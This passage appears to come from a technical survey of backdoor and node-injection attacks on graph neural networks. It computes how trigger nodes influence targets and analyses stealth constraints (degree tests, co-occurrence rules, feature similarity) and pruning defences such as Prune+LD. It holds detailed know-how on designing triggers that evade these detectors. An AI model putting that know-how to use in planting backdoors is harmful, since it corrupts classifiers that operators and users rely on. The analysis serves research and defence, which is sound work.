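They state this condition for small shifts, but it is necessary for shifts of any size because cross-entropy is convex in h_v here. Meeting it does not guarantee a flip, since v may move towards the target class without reaching it. If the model gives every class the same probability, w_t − w̄ equals the vector g from the neighbouring backdoor, divided by the number of classes.

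### Weight along a chain

Suppose the attacker hangs a chain on v, with u linked to v and w linked to u. Node v still has its two leaf neighbours. Counting self-loops, the degrees of v, u and w are 4, 3 and 2. In two layers, u's features can wait at u for one layer and then move, or move and then wait at v, while w's have to move twice. Their weights at v are

u: (1/√12)(1/4 + 1/3) ≈ 0.168,

w: (1/√12)(1/√6) ≈ 0.118.

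The second node gets about 70% of the weight of the first, so being two hops away is not a serious handicap in such a sparse part of the graph. A third node, x, linked to w, is beyond the hop limit and gets no weight. Adding x uses the loophole but hurts the attacker, because it raises w's degree to 3 and so reduces w's weight to 0.096.

The nodes along the way matter more than the distance itself. If the attacker links w to v's existing friend a instead of to a fake account, w's weight at v is

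1/(d_a √(d_v d_w)),

where each d counts the self-loop. With no other friends for a, this is 0.136. If a has 98 other friends, it is 0.004. The friend who accepts everybody is thus easy to link to but usually a poor route to the target, because that friend's many links dilute anything that passes through.

### Hubs

Now give v 98 leaf neighbours in place of two, and link a single trigger node to it directly. The trigger's weight falls from 0.265 to

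(1/√200)(1/100 + 1/2) ≈ 0.036.

For a well-connected v, the weight is roughly 0.35/√d_v, so quadrupling the number of links halves it.

The attack is harder than this sevenfold drop suggests, because v's other neighbours also provide evidence. Suppose that every ordinary node's features favour v's true class equally strongly. In the small graph, the trigger has to outweigh v's own features and two leaves that each have the same weight as the trigger. Its features must therefore favour the target class 3.7 times as strongly as an ordinary node's features favour the true class. At the hub, the trigger has to outweigh v and 98 leaves, which raises the factor to about 112. If the hub's neighbours belong to different classes, their evidence partly cancels and the attack is easier.

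A high degree weakens a feature trigger much less. The weight of v's own features at v rises slightly, from 0.444 in the small graph to 0.495 at the hub, because each leaf sends v's features back to it. On the same assumption about the neighbours, the change in v's features must be 2.5 times as strong as an ordinary node's push in the small graph and 8.2 times as strong at the hub. This depends on the neighbours being leaves, because neighbours with many links of their own return much less.

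A trigger node also has less influence on a target when it has many other neighbours. If a spammer links one fake account to 100 spam accounts, the fake account's weight at a target with two leaf neighbours is 0.013, compared with 0.265 if it links only to that target. This may be one reason why HGBA's replica, which links only to the victim, had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than the original trigger node on ACM (89.7% against 87.3%) and IMDB (88.9% against 83.4%). On DBLP, the original did slightly better.

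An operator could use the same effect as a defence by giving vulnerable nodes more links, as Chen, Peng and colleagues suggest. In the two-leaf example, six more friends with few links of their own would halve the trigger's weight. The new friends would have to belong to the node's correct class, however, because friends from other classes would also push the model towards a wrong label.

### Triggers with several nodes

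Most of the attacks allow three trigger nodes, and the number connected directly to the target makes a large difference. The table shows the trigger's total weight at v, with two leaf neighbours as before.

| Trigger | Total weight, one layer | Total weight, two layers |
|---|---|---|
| One node | 0.354 | 0.265 |
| Chain of two | 0.289 | 0.286 |
| Chain of three | 0.289 | 0.265 |
| Triangle, one corner linked to v | 0.250 | 0.269 |
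| One node linked to v and to two others | 0.250 | 0.302 |
| Three nodes, each linked to v | 0.866 | 0.577 |

When a single edge joins the trigger to the target, adding more nodes to the trigger has almost no effect. The extra nodes give the trigger more features to send, but they also raise the degree of the node that passes those features to the target. Three separate links to the target double the trigger's weight, but the target must then accept three requests.

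Adding a second trigger node raised UGBA's attack success rate on OGB-arxiv by 16 points. If only one of the two nodes is connected to the target, the trigger's total weight cannot explain a gain that large. UGBA's penalty on trigger nodes that do not resemble their neighbours may explain it. A second node connected only to the first has to resemble only the first, so its features can be further from the target's.

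### A surrogate with the wrong depth

An attacker who does not know how many layers the victim model has may put the signal too far from v to affect the model's prediction there. In a three-layer network, the last node of the three-node chain has a weight of 0.039 at v, so an attacker using a three-layer surrogate would have some reason to tune that node's features. Those features would have no effect at v in a two-layer victim, and in a one-layer victim the middle node's features would have no effect either.

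Training on poisoned nodes does not help if the only distinctive part of the trigger lies outside the victim's receptive field, because the poisoned nodes then look like ordinary nodes with wrong labels and the victim has no trigger to learn. The problem is milder when the surrogate has fewer layers than the victim. With a two-layer surrogate and a three-layer victim, the last node's untuned features add a little noise. The safest design for an unknown victim is a distinctive node directly next to the target, since its features reach the target in every model with at least one round of message passing.

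### What the ReLU changes

All of these weights come from a network without its ReLU, but they also limit the real one. By the chain rule, the effect of a small change in x_u on h_v is a sum over every walk of L steps from u to v, where waiting at a node counts as a step. Each walk contributes its mixing weights from S and the layers' weight matrices, and each ReLU on the way either passes a value on or blocks it. It follows that

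‖∂h_v^(L)/∂x_u‖ ≤ ‖W₀‖ ⋯ ‖W_{L−1}‖ · (S^L)_vu,

where ‖W‖ is the most by which W can stretch a vector. Bounds of this type are a standard way to describe over-squashing, the loss of distant information when a vector of fixed size has to summarise a fast-growing neighbourhood.

The bound is only an upper limit, and the attacker can partly raise it. Poisoned training can increase the weights for the trigger's features, but it doesn't change (S^L)_vu, which is determined by the graph. The attacker can also choose large feature values for an injected node, unless a constraint forbids it.

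Random walks give a more intuitive account of the same weights. Consider a walker who starts at v and at each step moves to a random neighbour or stays put, with equal probability for each option. If P_vu is the probability of ending at u after L steps, and d_v and d_u are the degrees with self-loops, then

(S^L)_vu = √(d_v/d_u) · P_vu.

Herath and colleagues use the same conversion between the two ways of normalising a graph. The walker reaches the trigger with probability 0.19 in the two-leaf example and 0.005 at the hub. These probabilities are the trigger's weights in a layer that takes a plain average over a node and its neighbours, so a single trigger on a hub loses even more weight in such a layer than in a GCN. If every walk has the same chance of passing through the ReLUs, the ReLUs scale all the weights by the same factor on average and don't change the ranking of nodes.

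### What experiments have measured

Chen, Peng and colleagues tested the effect of degree fairly directly. They divided nodes into four equal groups by degree and found the smallest number of trigger features needed to flip each node's prediction. The groups with higher degrees needed more features, and the trend was similar for every target class. The models in this test were unpoisoned. A poisoned model might behave differently, since training can strengthen the trigger, but a hub's many neighbors still dilute the trigger's influence.

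The evidence on distance comes from evasion and ordinary poisoning attacks, none of which taught the model a backdoor. Nettack's indirect "influencer" attack, which may change only nodes other than the target, is clearly weaker than its direct attack. Takahashi (2019), in *Indirect Adversarial Attacks via Poisoning Neighbors for Graph Convolutional Networks*, fooled classifiers by changing a single node two hops from the target. The attack by Dai, Zhu and Luo also worked from two hops away. An attack from that distance can therefore work against a two-layer network, as the chain calculation suggests.

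No backdoor study described so far tests the same trigger at one, two and three hops while keeping everything else fixed, and none isolates the effect of the victim model's depth. Chen, Peng and colleagues varied depth in their surrogate tests, but only together with other settings, so those tests cannot show how much depth matters.

The nearest thing to a comparison of depths is in Chen, Li and colleagues' tests on heterogeneous graphs. Five of their victims had two message-passing layers, and the sixth, HAN, had one. On ACM, the one-layer model was the easiest to attack for most of the older methods:

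| Attack | ASR on HAN (one layer) | ASR on the five two-layer models |
|---|---|---|
| SBA-Gen | 96% | 33–79% |
| GTA | 78% | 12–64% |
| UGBA | 99.7% | 19–57% |
| DPGBA | 63% | 37–100% |

The first three results fit the arithmetic, in which a trigger node next to the target has more weight with one layer than with two. But HAN also differs from the other models in how it weighs types of connection, and DPGBA shows the opposite pattern on most of those models, so the table is weak evidence about depth. A cleaner test would train GCNs with one, two and three layers on the same poisoned graph.

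### Spillover to other nodes

A trigger that reaches its target also reaches the target's neighbours, and a feature trigger does so more strongly than an injected node.

During training, a trigger's features also reach the poisoned node's neighbours. If a neighbour is correctly labelled, its label weakens the link between the trigger and the target class. Poisoning nodes with few neighbours reduces this effect, and UGBA's degree penalty encourages this choice.

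Spillover between targets can distort the ASR measured in testing. Suppose v and another target, v′, are linked, and each also has one leaf neighbour and one trigger node. At v, the features of its own trigger have a weight of 0.265, and those of v′'s trigger have a weight of 0.088. If both triggers carry the same features, v receives a third more of the trigger signal than it would if it were the only target. The second trigger also dilutes the clean signal that v′ would otherwise pass to v. The effect is less certain with generated triggers, because features generated for v′ may work poorly on v.

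Chen, Li and colleagues varied how many test nodes carried triggers at once, from a single node to all of them. At 1%, for example, they attached triggers to 1% of the test nodes, measured the ASR, and repeated this with new nodes until they had covered the whole test set. They then averaged the 100 results. With SBA-Gen and UGBA against GAT and RGCN, a network for graphs with several types of edge, the ASR rose steadily in some cases and fell steadily in others as the share of triggered nodes grew. The researchers suggest that nearby triggers reinforce one another when the ASR rises and send conflicting signals when it falls, but they did not test these explanations separately.

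The upper end of this test is extreme. ACM has 3,025 papers, 2,117 of them test nodes, so attaching a three-node trigger to every test node would add 6,351 trigger nodes, more than two for each real paper. Shared authors and subjects also connect the triggers by many routes. Spillover is probably weaker in ordinary citation graphs, but it is unlikely to be negligible. In the usual split, a tenth of all nodes are targets. If the test keeps the links between them, a node with four neighbours, the average on Cora, has about a one in three chance of being linked to at least one other target.

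Chen, Li and colleagues address this problem by attaching a trigger to one test node, recording the prediction, and removing the trigger before moving on to the next node. This need not be slow, because the hop limit means that only the part of the graph around the target has to be recomputed. For a two-layer GCN, that part is the nodes within two hops. Their degrees have to come from the full graph, because recounting links after cutting out those nodes would give the outermost ones the wrong degrees.

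Chen, Li and colleagues name the SPEAR and DPGBA papers as attaching triggers to many test nodes at once. They do not name UGBA, and the documentation for Dai and colleagues' code does not specify how many triggers a test attaches at a time. Attaching many at once matters most for SPEAR, because feature triggers spill over more strongly. Ding and colleagues also compute each trigger from the features of nodes around the target, so the trigger can depend on whether those nodes already carry triggers.

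Spillover is probably not the main reason for the high attack success rates on ordinary graphs. Chen, Li and colleagues ran UGBA and DPGBA on Cora, Pubmed and Flickr, apparently with one trigger at a time, and let the attacker add nodes and edges equal to 3% of those in the training set. UGBA averaged 94% and DPGBA 97%, close to the rates originally reported for the two attacks.

Which test is more realistic depends on the attacker. Someone who wants to hide a single account should expect the ASR measured one target at a time. A spammer with a ring of accounts that befriend one another may do better or worse than that, depending on how the triggers interact. Neither test counts the target's honest friends whose own predicted labels flip when the trigger is attached. Clean accuracy doesn't reflect these flips either if the experimenters measure it before attaching any triggers, yet a moderator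 might investigate if the labels of a whole group of friends changed on the same day.

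## Keeping degrees and feature combinations plausible

More links or stronger features can make a trigger more effective, but an operator can look for unusual numbers of links and odd combinations of features. A person can judge whether a change to an image is noticeable by comparing it with the original, but can't do the same for a graph of thousands of nodes. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) therefore defines "unnoticeable" statistically. Its attack, Nettack, may change edges only if the graph's degree distribution stays nearly the same, and may add a feature to a node only if it fits the features already there. Nettack isn't a backdoor, but later attacks that inject nodes have adapted both constraints.

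### The degree test

In many real graphs, the degrees roughly follow a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree d is proportional to d^(−α). Most nodes have few links and a few have very many. Nettack uses a test from *Two samples test for discrete power-law distributions* (Bessi, 2015). The test fits one power law to the degrees of the clean graph and another to those of the attacked graph, then checks whether a single power law would fit both almost as well.

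Let D be the list of all degrees that are at least d_min, and n the length of the list. The estimated exponent is

α ≈ 1 + n / Σ log(d / (d_min − ½)),

where the sum runs over D. This approximation comes from *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) and is valid when d_min is large. That is awkward for citation graphs, where a large d_min would exclude most of the nodes.

If l(D) is the log-likelihood of the degrees in D under the fitted power law, the test statistic is

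Λ = 2 l(D_clean) + 2 l(D_attacked) − 2 l(D_both),

where D_both pools the two lists. For large independent samples from the same power law, Λ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so a test at the usual 5% level would reject above 3.84. Zügner and colleagues argue that a person looking for manipulation would become suspicious much sooner. They set the critical p-value to 0.95, which means that Nettack accepts an edit only if

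Λ < 0.004.

The threshold works better as a limit on how far the fit may move. The 0.95 is not a true error rate, because the attacked graph is nearly a copy of the clean one and the two samples are far from independent.

Putting the estimated exponent into the likelihood shows what the test measures. If m is the average of log(d / (d_min − ½)) over a list, then

Λ = 2[(n₀ + n₁) log m_both − n₀ log m₀ − n₁ log m₁],

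where 0 stands for the clean graph and 1 for the attacked one. (The likelihood printed in the Nettack paper has a plus sign before the sum of log degrees, where a power law needs a minus.) Apart from the number of nodes, the test compares only the average log degree. It stops an attacker from adding many links without removing others. But the attacker may take one node from four links to eight and another from eight to four, and the test would even accept a graph in which nearly all nodes had the same degree, provided the average matched.

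### The co-occurrence rule

Nettack's second rule applies to binary features, such as words. Two common words can still look odd together if no document has ever used both. Deleting a word creates no new combination, so Nettack may always do that. To decide which words it may add, Zügner and colleagues link every pair of words that occur together in some document. Let S_u be the set of words in document u, let E_ij be 1 if words i and j have occurred together and 0 if not, and let d_j be the number of words that j has occurred with. Word i then gets the score

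p(i | S_u) = (1/|S_u|) Σ_{j in S_u} E_ij / d_j.

This is the probability of reaching i by picking a random word in the document and moving to a random word that has occurred with it. Nettack may add i if this probability is more than half its maximum, which a word reaches when it has occurred with every word in S_u.

Suppose a paper contains the words "Bayesian", "inference" and "approach", which have occurred with 20, 50 and 500 other words respectively. The highest possible score is (1/20 + 1/50 + 1/500)/3 = 0.024, so the threshold is 0.012. A word that has occurred only with "Bayesian" scores 0.017 and passes, although it forms new pairs with the other two. A word that has occurred with "inference" and "approach" but never with "Bayesian" scores 0.007 and fails. The rule permits some new pairs, as long as the added word has occurred with the paper's more distinctive words.

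Without the constraints, Nettack added "david" to papers about neural networks and "chemical" to papers about probabilistic models, although neither word had appeared in the class it was added to. With the constraints, its most frequent additions to the neural network papers included "probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference". Even with the constraints, the share of target nodes on Cora that a retrained GCN classified correctly fell from 90% to 1%.

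### Adapting the rules to injected nodes

Chen, Peng and colleagues add a co-occurrence filter to their neighbouring backdoor. The trigger node may have only features that have occurred at least once with one of the target node's features. The filter did not significantly reduce the success rate, and a trigger with about as many features as an average node was enough to flip the predictions for most targets.

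This filter is weaker than Nettack's rule. A single co-occurrence is enough for a word to pass, even with a word as common as "approach", so the filter excludes very little when the target contains a few common words. It also compares the trigger's words with those of a different document, the target, and doesn't check whether the trigger's own words have ever occurred together, which was the original reason for the rule. Because the permitted features depend on the target, the attacker can no longer be sure that one trigger will suit every node.

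An attacker who injects nodes has to decide each new node's degree, meaning how many links it has. Fang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *GANI*, note that earlier attacks usually gave every injected node the same degree, such as the graph's average, and argue that many new nodes with identical degrees are easy to detect. GANI aims to lower a model's overall accuracy rather than plant a backdoor. For each injected node, it picks a random real node and copies its degree, up to twice the average. In the paper's plots, the degree distribution looked similar to the clean one even with 10% more nodes injected.

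Fang and colleagues also ran DOMINANT, an outlier detector that uses both links and features, on graphs with 5% injected nodes. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random injected node as more anomalous than a random real one, was between 0.20 and 0.49. This is below the 0.5 expected by chance, so the detector tended to rate the injected nodes as more normal than the real ones. That can also expose them, since reversing the ranking on Pubmed would give an AUC of 0.80. A search for duplicate features would be a simpler way to find them, because GANI gives identical features to all injected nodes with the same assigned label.

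Matching the degrees of real nodes would make a backdoor weaker and harder to insert. In the example with two leaf neighbours, giving the trigger node four links, about the average on Cora, would cut its weight at the target from 0.265 to 0.10. The attacker would also need to get three more links accepted.

*HeteroHBA* limits how many links a trigger node can have to each type of neighbour in a heterogeneous graph. The limit is the 90th percentile of the number of links that real nodes of the trigger's type have to neighbours of that type. The method uses a percentile because a few very well-connected nodes would distort an average, and it sets a limit because a trigger with too many links would stand out as a hub. But the attack gives every trigger node exactly the maximum number of links, so the triggers form a spike high in the distribution unless most real nodes also have that many. This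 is the uniformity that Fang and colleagues warn about. HeteroHBA also has a penalty that makes triggers link to different neighbours, but it doesn't vary the number of links.

### What a whole-graph test could detect

UGBA has no degree constraint, so its triggers show how much such a constraint would matter. With three trigger nodes per poisoned node, its usual budgets allow 30 trigger nodes on Cora and 480 on OGB-arxiv, equal to 1.4% and 0.35% of the nodes in the training graphs.

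The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, another common check, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Only the trigger nodes and the poisoned nodes can alter the degree distribution, so their combined number limits how large this gap can be, whatever the triggers look like.

The answer for Λ depends on the degrees. Suppose that d_min is 1 and that the typical (geometric mean) degree in the training graph is 2.5 on Cora and 5 on OGB-arxiv. These are rough guesses, consistent with arithmetic means of about 3.2 and 11. Suppose also that the poisoned nodes have typical degrees and that one edge joins each trigger to its poisoned node.

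| | Cora | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the training graph | 2,166 | 135,474 |
| Largest possible KS distance | 0.018 | 0.0047 |
| KS distance needed for significance at 5% | 0.041 | 0.0052 |
| Λ if every trigger is a triangle | below 0.001 | 0.08 |
| Λ if every trigger is a chain | 0.009 | 0.19 |
| Λ needed for significance at 5% | 3.84 | 3.84 |

At the usual significance level, neither test could detect the attack. Nettack's threshold of 0.004 is much stricter, and UGBA would exceed it by a factor of 20 or more on OGB-arxiv with either shape. On Cora the result is close and would change with slightly different assumptions. OGB-arxiv has the larger Λ despite its smaller share of trigger nodes because Λ grows with the square of the number of trigger nodes, divided by the size of the graph.

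So a degree constraint can restrict an attacker, but only at a threshold that an operator would find hard to use as an alarm. If 5,000 ordinary accounts joined a graph the size of OGB-arxiv, with degrees drawn from the same power law, Λ would exceed 0.004 by chance about 63% of the time, even before counting the links they added to older accounts. Both tests also need a clean graph for comparison, which an operator who receives an already poisoned graph does not have.

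### Checking one attachment at a time

A local test, such as a limit on how much any node's degree may grow, avoids averaging over the whole graph. *EvA* (2025), a paper on attacks that rewire graphs, describes such limits and notes that without them an attack can more than double a node's degree while staying within its global budget. One new link doubles the degree of a poisoned node that had only one. A 50% limit on growth would block that link, but it would still allow one new link to any node that already had two or more. The operator would need dated records of links to apply the limit.

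The new neighbour may be easier to spot. If a UGBA trigger is a triangle, cutting one edge separates exactly three nodes that are all linked to one another. An operator can quickly list every such group in a graph, and 160 extra ones could be conspicuous even though they barely change the average degree. They would stand out less if many such groups occur naturally, since three friends who join a social network together may look the same. A chain of three is less distinctive than a triangle, and a single trigger node with one link looks like any new user with one friend.

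A feature trigger changes no degrees, and Chen, Li and colleagues' HGBA needs only one new link, so these triggers are even harder to find by inspecting the graph's structure. An operator can still test how the model responds to them. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026) argues that any effective trigger must either contain several nodes that form a distinctive pattern or have a few nodes with abnormally strong influence on the target. In a test on Cora with ten three-node triggers from DPGBA, masking trigger nodes made the results vary much more than masking ordinary nodes.

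Other structural measures, such as centrality, may help less against backdoors than against rewiring. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that the changes made by attacks such as Nettack have notably higher betweenness and closeness centrality than the original graph. A small trigger attached to one node, however, is on the graph's periphery. If the trigger is a triangle, its two outer nodes lie on no shortest path between other nodes, so their betweenness is zero.

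### Does matching the statistics make an edit natural?

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, object that preserving a graph's statistics does little to ensure that its meaning is preserved. An attacker who repeatedly picks two edges and swaps their endpoints can eventually rewire the whole graph without changing any node's degree. They also tested whether common edge budgets preserve a node's true class, using synthetic graphs in which the most likely class is known exactly. For most nodes, the budgets allowed many changes that made a different class the most likely one, so it would be correct for a model's prediction to change in those cases.

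The second part of the objection applies less to small triggers. In those synthetic graphs, linked nodes are more likely to share a class, and each link to a node of known class counts equally as evidence. One link to a target-class node can cancel the evidence from one genuine link, but this would change the most likely class only if the other evidence was nearly balanced. The first part applies in full, because a trigger can match the degree distribution and still be an attachment that no ordinary user would create.

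In *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Jo, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested how easily an attacker can get around such statistics. They used Nettack's likelihood-ratio test and three KS tests, on degrees, clustering (how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other) and the similarity between nodes and their neighbours. For each test, they generated four times as many malicious edges as they needed on Cora, then greedily added those that raised the test's score least. This lowered the scores by 64% to 100%, while the attack lost at most two percentage points of effectiveness and became stronger when evading two of the tests. All four scores stayed near zero until the added edges reached 5–12% of the original number, and none became significant below 10%. UGBA's triangle triggers would increase the number of edges by about 1.2% in Cora's training graph and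 0.09% in OGB-arxiv's.

As an alternative, Jo and colleagues train a GNN to score how suspicious each edge is. Their measure, HideNSeek, is the AUC of those scores, which remains informative when there are only a few malicious edges among thousands of legitimate ones. The edge scorer outperformed eleven competitors in 23 of 28 comparisons. They developed it mainly for attacks that rewire existing nodes, so it would need separate testing on injected triggers.

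Papers still cite degree preservation as evidence of stealth. *Blackknife* (2026), a rewiring attack on heterogeneous graphs, pairs every deleted edge with an added one of the same type, so each target keeps its degree. A test on the targets' degrees can't detect this, but the attack gives the targets different neighbours, which is the kind of change Gosch and colleagues have in mind.

The best defence of these constraints is that each one models a particular defender. Nettack's constraints model someone who compares degree distributions and looks for strange combinations of words, and an attack that satisfies them would get past that person. This is reasonable to show, as long as nobody concludes that the attack is unnoticeable in general. Jo and colleagues accept the framing but argue that these defenders are unrealistically naive, and that a useful constraint should force the attacker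 to give up some effectiveness. Dai and colleagues designed UGBA with a different defender in mind, one who deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features.

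## Making a trigger resemble its neighbours

Deleting edges between dissimilar nodes is a sensible defence only if most legitimate edges join similar nodes. Researchers measure this tendency, called homophily, in three ways, and a trigger can score well on one measure and badly on another.

### Three measures of homophily

Label homophily is another name for edge homophily, which compares only the classes of linked nodes. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, define two measures that use features instead, because an attacker does not know every label. Edge similarity compares the two ends of a link:

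cos(x_u, x_v) = x_u · x_v / (‖x_u‖ ‖x_v‖).

Neighbourhood similarity compares a node with all its neighbours at once:

h_v = cos(x_v, r_v), where r_v = Σ_{j in N(v)} x_j / √(d_j d_v).

N(v) is the set of v's neighbours. Pan and Chen call this measure feature-based homophily and leave open how to combine the neighbours.

Suppose an account has four interests and four friends, and each friend has only one interest, a different one of those four. Each edge has a cosine similarity of 0.5, because the two profiles share one interest and contain four and one interests respectively. But the friends together have exactly the account's interests, so if they all have the same degree, the neighbourhood similarity is 1. If the attacker links a trigger node whose only interest is a fifth one, the new edge has a similarity of 0, while the neighbourhood similarity only drops to 0.89. Cutting edges with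 a similarity below 0.3 would remove only the trigger's edge, but raising the threshold to 0.6 would also remove the edges to all four friends.

The two measures are related in one direction. If every edge of v has a similarity of at least some positive T, then

x_v · r_v ≥ T ‖x_v‖ Σ_j ‖x_j‖ / √(d_j d_v) ≥ T ‖x_v‖ ‖r_v‖,

so v's neighbourhood similarity is also at least T. The converse fails, as the fifth interest shows.

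Label homophily can differ from both. Chen, Yang and colleagues' figures include these:

| Graph | Label homophily | Average neighbourhood similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Computers (products bought together) | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Chameleon | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Squirrel | 0.23 | 0.58 |

Most links in Chameleon and Squirrel join nodes of different classes, yet the nodes' features resemble their neighbours' more than in Computers, where most links join nodes of the same class. Measured feature similarity also depends on how researchers prepare the data. Pan and Chen report an average of 0.18 for clean nodes on Cora, less than a third of the value in the table, so a threshold taken from one paper may make no sense in another.

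### Why early triggers stood out

The early attacks were not designed to make a trigger node resemble the node it was linked to. SBA chooses its trigger features at random. GTA tunes its triggers only to change the prediction, and features that push a node out of its class tend to differ from the node's own features.

On the four benchmark graphs, Pan and Chen found that average neighbourhood similarity ranged from 0.18 to 0.83 for clean nodes and from −0.12 to −0.05 for GTA's trigger nodes. Cosine similarity cannot be negative between two lists of non-negative numbers, such as Cora's word features, so GTA must have given its trigger nodes negative feature values on Cora. An operator could find those values without measuring similarity.

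### Prune and Prune+LD

Dai and colleagues propose two defences based on edge similarity. Prune deletes the edges with the lowest cosine similarity, about 10% of them. This can disconnect the trigger from the poisoned node or break the trigger's internal links. The poisoned node still has its false label, so Prune+LD (for "label discarding") also drops the labels of the nodes at both ends of each deleted edge.

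They tested both defences on OGB-arxiv with a GraphSAGE model and 2,400 poisoned nodes.

| Defence | ASR of SBA-Samp | ASR of SBA-Gen | ASR of GTA | Clean accuracy, GTA | Clean accuracy, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 70.8% | 94.8% | 65.6% | 65.5% |
| Prune | 8.9% | 31.2% | 1.4% | 64.5% | 62.2% |
| Prune+LD | 3.2% | 15.3% | 0.04% | 64.1% | 62.6% |

GTA was the strongest attack without a defence and the weakest with one. Its tuning probably makes its trigger features less like those of real nodes than SBA-Gen's randomly drawn features are.

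Dai and colleagues call the effect on accuracy negligible. That is fair for the poisoned graph, where the accuracy of the model attacked with GTA fell by 1.1 points with Prune and 1.5 with Prune+LD. But pruning the unpoisoned graph lowered accuracy by about three points, and an operator who doesn't know whether anyone has attacked the graph has to allow for that loss too. It is unclear why pruning did more harm to accuracy on the unpoisoned graph.

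Discarding labels could leave few labelled nodes in a dense graph. If the deleted edges were spread at random, a node with k neighbours would keep its label with probability 0.9^k, which is 31% for a node with 11 neighbours, roughly the average in OGB-arxiv's training graph. Edges between dissimilar nodes probably cluster around unusual nodes, so fewer labels should be lost in practice, and discarding them did little harm in this test.

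### A homophily term for injection attacks

Chen, Yang and colleagues explain why evasion attacks that inject nodes, such as TDGIA and AGIA, are both powerful and easy to prune. Suppose an attacker who can rewire the graph would link the target v to an existing node b from another class. An attacker who can only inject nodes can place a new node u between them, linked to both. In a linear one-layer GCN, u affects v exactly as the direct link would have if

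x_u = √(3/(d_b + 1)) · x_b,

where d_b is b's degree before the attack, with its self-loop. The injecting attacker can then keep improving x_u, whereas the rewiring attacker has to take b's features as they are. Injection is therefore at least as harmful, but the improvements move u's features away from v's.

They prove that the similarity between u and v never rises during this tuning, assuming that a node's features are 1 for its own class and −1/(C − 1) for each of the others, where C is the number of classes. With two classes, the result is trivial because nodes from different classes already have a cosine similarity of −1, the lowest possible value. With three, the cosine starts at −0.5 and can fall to about −0.82 before u's features reach the limits of the real data. The assumption also means that features determine labels exactly, so the proof doesn't cover graphs such as Computers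 or Squirrel, where label homophily and feature similarity differ.

Their remedy is to reward injected nodes for resembling their neighbours. If V_I is the set of injected nodes and L_atk the original attack loss, the attacker minimises

L_atk − λ · (1/|V_I|) Σ_{u in V_I} h_u.

Chen, Yang and colleagues added this term to five injection attacks. The table shows the accuracy of the best defence that filters neighbours by similarity, and of a plain network that ignores the graph. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

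| Graph | No attack | Attacks without the term | Attacks with the term | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.7% | 83.1–83.6% | 42.2–57.0% | 61.8% |
| Citeseer | 74.9% | 74.7–74.8% | 60.9–70.2% | 65.6% |
| Computers | 93.2% | 84.9–88.3% | 74.8–80.9% | 84.1% |
| OGB-arxiv | 70.8% | 64.5–68.5% | 45.6–59.3% | 52.5% |

Without the term, the defences stopped most of the damage. With it, all five attacks on Cora and Computers made the best similarity-based defence perform worse than a model that uses no neighbours. These results are weak evidence about a backdoor with ten poisoned nodes, because the attacks were large and designed to cause errors of any kind. On Cora, they could add 60 nodes with up to 20 links each, which increased the number of edges by 23%.

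The disguise also weakened the attacks on an undefended GCN as λ rose, because features that would have caused more errors were too unlike those of the neighbours.

### UGBA's similarity constraint

UGBA applies the same idea to a backdoor but uses edge similarity, the measure that Prune checks. Let E_B^i be the set of edges created by the trigger for node i, including the links inside the trigger and the one that attaches it. Dai and colleagues require

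min_{(u,v) in E_B^i} cos(x_u, x_v) ≥ T.

A generator cannot easily learn from a hard condition, so they turn it into a loss:

L_c = Σ_{i in V} Σ_{(u,v) in E_B^i} max(0, T − cos(x_u, x_v)).

This is a hinge loss, so only edges below the threshold add to the sum, each by its shortfall. The generator minimises the attack loss plus β·L_c, where β sets how much weight resemblance gets. The sum covers every node in the training graph, not just the poisoned ones, so that triggers for later targets are also likely to meet the threshold.

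Dai and colleagues chose T by a search on validation data, and they suggest setting it according to the graph's average edge similarity. They used 0.5 for Cora, Pubmed and Flickr and 0.8 for OGB-arxiv. Prune's cut-offs were about 0.1 for Cora, 0.2 for Pubmed, 0.4 for Flickr and 0.8 for OGB-arxiv. When they varied T against Prune+LD, it had to exceed 0.2 on Pubmed and 0.8 on OGB-arxiv, which match Prune's cut-offs. T therefore needs to be above the defender's cut-off. The average is usually a safe choice because it is higher than the similarity of the lowest tenth of edges. A defender could raise the cut-off above T, but would then delete a large share of the legitimate edges.

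The constraint leaves the attacker a lot of freedom. A feature vector whose cosine with the target node's features is T has one part parallel to those features and one part perpendicular to them, and the attacker can choose the direction of the perpendicular part. That part is √(1 − T²) times as long as the full vector, or 87% of its length at T = 0.5 and 60% at T = 0.8. If it points in the same direction for every poisoned node, the model can learn to associate that direction with the target class. The attacker can also make the vector longer, since its length doesn't affect the cosine.

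A second trigger node linked only to the first can differ even more from the target. At T = 0.8, each link allows an angle of up to 37 degrees, so the second node can be 74 degrees from the target, a cosine of only 0.28. This may be why trigger size matters more against a defence. On OGB-arxiv, Prune+LD reduced UGBA's ASR from 83% to 65% with one trigger node, but only from 99% to 94% with two.

### Results against pruning

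The main tests used only 10 to 160 poisoned nodes, and each figure is again an average over three architectures.

| Graph | UGBA, Prune | UGBA, Prune+LD | GTA, Prune | GTA, Prune+LD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 98.9% | 95.3% | 17.6% | 18.4% |
| Pubmed | 92.9% | 93.1% | 28.1% | 22.0% |
| Flickr | 90.3% | 96.8% | 0% | 0% |
| OGB-arxiv | 93.1% | 91.0% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

UGBA's average stayed above 90% throughout, although some individual results were lower. On OGB-arxiv with Prune+LD, it reached 85% against GraphSAGE. On Flickr with Prune, it averaged 72% against GAT, with a standard deviation of 27 points, so some runs must have done much worse than others.

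To find out how much the disguise contributes, Dai and colleagues set β to 0 and retuned the attack. Full UGBA beat this version by a large margin against Prune+LD on Pubmed and OGB-arxiv, so choosing the poisoned nodes carefully was not enough to get past the defence.

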